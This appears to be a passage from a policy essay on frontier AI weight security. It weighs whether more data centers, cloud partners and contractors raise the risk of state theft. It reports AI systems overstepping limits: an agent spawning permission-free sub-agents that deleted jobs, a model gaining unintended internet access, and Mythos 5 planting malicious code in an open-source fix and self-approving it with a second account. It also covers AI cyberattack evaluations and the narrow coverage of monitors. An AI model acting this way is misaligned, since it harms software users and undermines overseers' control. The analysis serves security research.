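If all four claims are true, developers are moving further from security that can resist state attackers. The first two claims are easier to support than the last two, and the third is overstated.

### How fast the places are multiplying

Outsiders can count cloud partners, announced campuses and a few government machines, but not the copies of a model or the buildings that hold them, which would be more useful to know.

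| What to count | Latest public figure | Direction | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies that sell Claude | Three | Up from two in late 2025 | How many of their data centers hold the weights |
| Classified clouds that run a Claude model | Two | Unknown | How many buildings, and who can reach the machines |
| Government laboratory machines that run an OpenAI reasoning model | One, Venado | Up from none known before 2025 | Whether newer models have followed o3 |
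| Large campuses that OpenAI uses | At least three: two Fairwater campuses and Abilene | Up, with more planned | Which of them hold current weights |
| Foreign projects involving US frontier developers | At least four | Up since early 2025 | Whether any will hold frontier weights |
| Sites in one training run | More than one, for Google's Gemini | Probably up | The number |
| Copies of one model | None published | Almost certainly up with demand | The number |
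| People who can copy the weights | None published | Standing access down at Anthropic in 2026 | The number at any developer |

The publicly verifiable figures have risen by one or two at a time, so they support the claim that weights are held in more places better than the claim that those places are multiplying quickly. The number of copies of the weights has probably risen much faster, but a developer may be able to fit many of the new copies into buildings it already uses.

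Sites are also getting bigger. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site's capacity doubles every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. If a developer's total capacity grew fourfold in a year and its average site grew as fast as the largest, it would need only about 20 percent more sites. The real increase is probably larger, because developers keep using their older and smaller sites.

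Some of the places that store weights may even be disappearing. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware, including laptops. She expected them to move the weights back into data centers. A developer that removed weights from 20 laptops and opened five data centers would have fewer places to guard, and the remaining ones would be much harder to steal from.

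The premise is therefore quite safe for the number of outside organisations and probably true for the number of buildings. Only the developers and their hosts know how quickly the number of buildings is growing.

### Where the best models run

In February 2026 the second premise was mostly true of Anthropic, which sold its best model, Opus 4.6, through its own service and all three cloud partners. The classified clouds were an exception. According to Anthropic's list of models, the most capable version of Claude Gov was built on Sonnet 4.5, an older model, so a spy in those clouds would have stolen a less valuable model than the one ordinary customers were using.

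By August, Anthropic had models at three levels of access. Only its staff used Model 2. Invited organisations could use Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. Everyone else could use Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, according to ai.rud.is. Fable 5 comes with more classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests.

Limiting who could use Mythos 5 therefore did not protect it from theft. Someone who copied the weights from a machine serving Fable 5 would have Mythos 5, because the classifiers would not be copied with them. Restricting who may use a model without classifiers is a sensible way to prevent misuse by customers, but it protects the weights only if the developer also keeps them off the machines that serve everyone else.

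Model 2 really was confined to Anthropic, but how much this helped depends on how far ahead it was. It scored about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index. thezvi equates this to roughly a month of progress but suspects that the index understates the gap. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. If the index is the better guide, a thief who stole Fable 5 instead of Model 2 would be only about a month behind. Judging by the researcher test, the thief would be further behind, and in the ability that a rival state would probably want most.

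Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it trains but does not intend to release. It has not presented keeping the model internal as a defence against theft. Its staff's heavy use of the model still requires a lot of computing power, and Anthropic has not disclosed where the machines that run it are located or whether they are better protected than the ones that serve customers.

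A developer also has strong reasons to serve its best model widely. Training costs the same however few people use the model, and customers can switch to a competitor with a better one. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A delay like this limits the number of copies for a while and gives the developer time to improve security, but the copies still spread once it releases the model.

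So the premise holds for most of the models a thief would want. When new sites don't get the best model, they usually get one that is only slightly worse, or the same one a few months later.

### Easier routes into the developer

A state may not need any of the new sites to steal the weights. It could recruit one of the developer's engineers, compromise a software supplier, or break into the developer's own network. All of these were possible when the developer had only one data center.

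The public record gives this objection some support. Thiergart cited a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. Neither took model weights, but they didn't need a remote data center to get what they took.

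The developer's own AI agents may be another route for attackers. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is, old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic had no logs or automated monitoring of the employee's AI use, so it learned of the agents only because the jobs were missing. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this, but it still does not monitor all AI use on sensitive clusters. An attacker who could give such an agent instructions would have had an insider's access without recruiting anyone.

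But an added site can start to matter once the developer secures the easier routes. Suppose, with invented prices, that stealing the weights would cost a state $2 million through the developer's login system or $5 million through a newly added cloud site. The state would choose the login system, and the new site would make no difference. If the developer then improved the login system until an attack on it cost $20 million, the state would switch to the cloud site and spend $5 million, still within RAND's $10 million ceiling for a routine state operation. Without the cloud site, the same improvement would have raised the state's cost to $20 million, above that ceiling.

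The third premise becomes more accurate as central hardening succeeds, because a growing share of the remaining risk is at the sites, especially those that other companies run.

The objection also treats all states alike. Russia might already have a way into a developer's network, while the UAE might not. A data center in Abu Dhabi would give the UAE's government physical access to the servers, which would add another possible thief as well as another route to the weights.

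The premise is still too strong if it covers each new site, because another hall on the same campus gives a state attacker almost nothing new to exploit. It is much more plausible for sites that bring a new operator, a new host government, or a connection that the developer cannot limit.

### Whether protection can keep up

The best objection to the fourth premise is that a developer can improve protection at every site at once, because central controls such as hardware keys cost little to extend to a new site. A developer that adds 20 percent more sites a year would need to cut the risk at each site by only about 17 percent a year to keep the total risk from rising.

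Developers have shown that they can improve their security. Anthropic wrote that its ASL-3 standard proved feasible overall, and that it had been improving those safeguards since activating them in May 2025. ASL-3 also covers Anthropic's cloud deployments, so the company has at least tried to improve security at many sites together. This is an achievement against criminals, but the attackers at issue here are outside the scope of ASL-3.

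A mistake in a central control also reaches every site that relies on it. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one setting, meant only for internal use, had turned off both the filters and the logging of what they would have caught. The mistake had nothing to do with storing weights, but a similar one in a central egress rule could remove the limit on outgoing data at every site, along with the record of what left.

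During Anthropic's tests of its models' hacking abilities, a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times, by thezvi's count. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed old records after incidents at OpenAI. According to Anthropic, the cause was a misconfiguration at an outside evaluation firm. Such oversights become more likely as a developer adds partners.

Anthropic chose to disclose these failures, so they do not show that it is less careful than its competitors. Its own assessment is still discouraging. After developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and judged that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. In August it added that the contractor gap made it more likely that similar problems existed undiscovered. RAND warned in 2024 that avoiding significant security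 gaps is "highly challenging", although it considered most of its urgent recommendations feasible.

New buildings could be much better protected than old ones if developers design them for security. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all at SL5. RAND's August 2026 design for an inference data center suggests that it can, if the operator accepts fixed software and very limited connections. If developers moved their best models into such buildings and removed them from the others, expansion could make the weights safer.

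They do not seem to be doing this yet. Much of the new capacity belongs to cloud companies, and ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic says it is expanding across providers with uneven security maturity. A well-protected new campus also does little to protect a model that the developer still serves from less secure sites.

Competition may slow the work further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for any developer whose models could fully automate the work of large research teams. The company will not commit to this alone because it fears falling behind developers with weaker protections. It does promise, whatever others do, to pursue ambitious research into defending against the best-resourced attackers. If every developer waits for the others, they can all agree that SL4 is necessary and still not build it.

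The same policy describes another way to close the gap, a credible agreement between states not to steal each other's weights. Developers in those states would no longer have to defend against the other members, so all their sites would need less protection. But a stolen copy is easy to hide, so a state would have difficulty proving that it had kept its promise.

Based on the public evidence, the fourth premise is probably right about the most capable states over the next year or two. It is much less convincing about criminals, because the controls a developer can extend cheaply can greatly improve its protection against them.

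### AI systems as attackers

Attackers are improving too, although the first four premises treat them as fixed. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, measures how well these models carry out cyberattacks. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

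AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of one test. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. A second test, "Cooling Tower", simulates a network with industrial equipment.

| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Average steps out of 32 | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
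|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | 16 | No |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given | No completion reported |

With ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be chance. The progress from Opus 4.6 is harder to attribute to chance, and it fits AISI's other measurements. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November estimate of eight months. AISI measures a task's length by how long an expert would take to complete it. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the February trend.

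If the length of tasks that AI models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, attackers' models could complete tasks about 12 times as long by the end of a 17-month data center build as at the start. AISI warns that its fitted curve is not a prediction. Still, a site designed to resist this year's attacks may be inadequate by the time it opens.

These results do not show that a model could steal frontier weights. AISI gave the models network access at the start, whereas a real attacker has to gain access first. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. A thief at a frontier developer would also have to defeat two-person approval and then send terabytes past an egress limit, and the simulations tested neither.

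Later, in July, AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs a model took unauthorised actions against real targets on the internet. ai.rud.is counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious, the model hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for open-source software, then used a second account under its control to approve the change. AISI had given the models internet access, and Mythos 5 was running without its cyber safeguards. The attempt combined an attack through a software supplier with a fake second approver, both of which matter for the security of weights, but it does not show that Mythos 5 could breach a data center.

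### Many sites at once

An attacker who relies on human experts has to spread them thinly to attack many sites. A team of 100 could send only three or four people to each of 30 sites.

Automation weakens that limit. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which would cost $500 at RAND's 2024 price of half a cent per thousand tokens. One attempt at each of 30 networks would therefore cost $15,000. At the pace AISI estimates, experts would need 600 hours for the same 30 networks. A frontier model's price may be several times higher, and a real data center would take far more work, but neither would be a serious obstacle for a state.

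Automation probably helps attackers most in finding systems that lack a standard protection. A person might not have time to check every backup system and test server at 30 sites for one with no egress limit, but software can keep checking all of them, including any the developer adds next month. Automation helps much less with bribing a technician or carrying a drive past a guard, so it mainly increases the danger from remote attacks.

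This already seems to be happening outside tests. Anthropic's (2026) report on misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026 found that attackers using AI can work faster and against a wider range of targets with fewer resources. The cases involve only accounts that Anthropic identified among its own customers, so they probably leave out the most careful state attackers.

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos could do, pointing out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that other researchers thought smaller, openly available models could already do much of the same. This makes Mythos less exceptional, but it is bad news for defenders, because a state would not need Anthropic's permission to use the alternatives. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, already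 matched Opus 4.6 by averaging 17 steps in what appears to be AISI's 32-step test.

Defenders can automate as well. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic found 10,000 critical software flaws in a month, according to The Next Web. Defenders also gain from scale, because when a supplier fixes a flaw in shared software, every site that installs the fix benefits. They can inspect their own source code and network plans, which an outside attacker first has to steal.

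However, someone has to test and install each fix, and an operator may not want to restart thousands of busy machines. AI monitoring has limits too. Anthropic's monitors examined only 0.2 percent of the internal AI traffic in which its cyber incidents occurred. If that traffic contained 100 harmful exchanges and the monitors sampled each independently, they would have an 18 percent chance of examining at least one. People reviewed only about 50 suspicious cases a week. A developer can raise the sampling rate fairly cheaply, but it also needs enough staff to investigate what the monitors find.

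Over time, automation might favour a careful developer that fixes flaws quickly and allows few exceptions to its rules, but during rapid growth it seems more likely to favour the attacker, who needs to find only one new site where the rules do not yet apply.

### The contractors' key and the missing record of attempts

In April 2026, contractors misused a key to reach Mythos Preview, but they did not steal its weights. Such a key only lets its holder send requests to a model, not read the files on the servers, and Anthropic says that nobody entered its core networks.

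We can learn more from the incident about outside organisations and detection. The route through the contractors' platform stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview ran there without its blocking filters for biological weapons. According to The Next Web, Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip. Without the tip, it might have taken much longer to notice the misuse.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes an unauthorised group that used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. This may be the same incident, though the two accounts differ in their details. Either way, no new data center was involved. The incident supports the claim that adding organisations leads to more overlooked flaws, but not the claim that adding buildings does.

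There is very little public information about attempts to steal weights. On September 30, 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to weights, and for details of the companies' defences. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story by Alper, reported that the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

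Senators had asked similar questions in April, in letters to nine AI companies published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). The letters asked how the companies detect Chinese espionage, whether they can prevent the theft of their models, and whether they would notify the government of a threat. Unlike Khanna's letters, these also went to Microsoft and Amazon. Khanna's omission of the two companies matters because a cloud company might be the first to notice an intruder in its own building, and the developer can report only what its host tells it.

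The letters show that members of both parties are worried, but are not evidence of any theft. Full answers could help test the third premise. It would be stronger if many known attempts were aimed at cloud companies or contractors, while new sites would look less important if nearly all were aimed at employees and login systems. The answers would still leave out attempts that nobody noticed, which may include most of those by capable states.

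### Two meanings of "further from"

Moving "further from" state-resistant security can mean that theft is more likely today, or that a developer has more work left to reach SL5. The risk of theft and the remaining work often increase together, but one can rise while the other falls.

How much hardening remains depends on how secure developers are now. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. Some seemed to be much lower. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force and talks to these companies, but she stressed that this was her own estimate and that nothing public confirmed it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from 2026, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3. Neither estimate is an audit. Together they are consistent with modest progress, but they could also reflect different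 judgments of the same level.

If developers are at about SL3, they are two levels short of SL5, and those levels are much harder than the ones they have completed. In 2025, Thiergart thought the effort to reach SL5 was about three years late but could still succeed.

New sites add to this work if the developer intends to keep its best model at all of them. Twelve sites would need twelve sets of protected rooms, guards and vetted staff. If the developer intends to withdraw the model to two specially built sites, ten more ordinary sites add no construction to the SL5 project. But they make the withdrawal harder, because more customers will depend on the model by then and two sites may not be able to serve them all.

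Using more kinds of equipment adds security work even if the number of sites stays the same. Thiergart argued that a more complex system has a larger attack surface, and that reaching SL5 would require radically simpler systems. A developer that runs its model on three companies' clouds with three kinds of accelerator has to secure three sets of hardware and software, or stop using some of them.

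Suppose a developer adds ten ordinary cloud sites this year and also builds a working prototype of an isolated network. Theft becomes more likely this year because the new sites hold copies of its best model and the prototype doesn't protect any of them yet. But building the prototype teaches the developer some of what it needs to know to build an SL5 site. The following year, it could move its best model to such a site and delete the other copies, which would greatly reduce the chance of theft. If it keeps the copies at the ten cloud sites, a thief could still steal the model from one of them.
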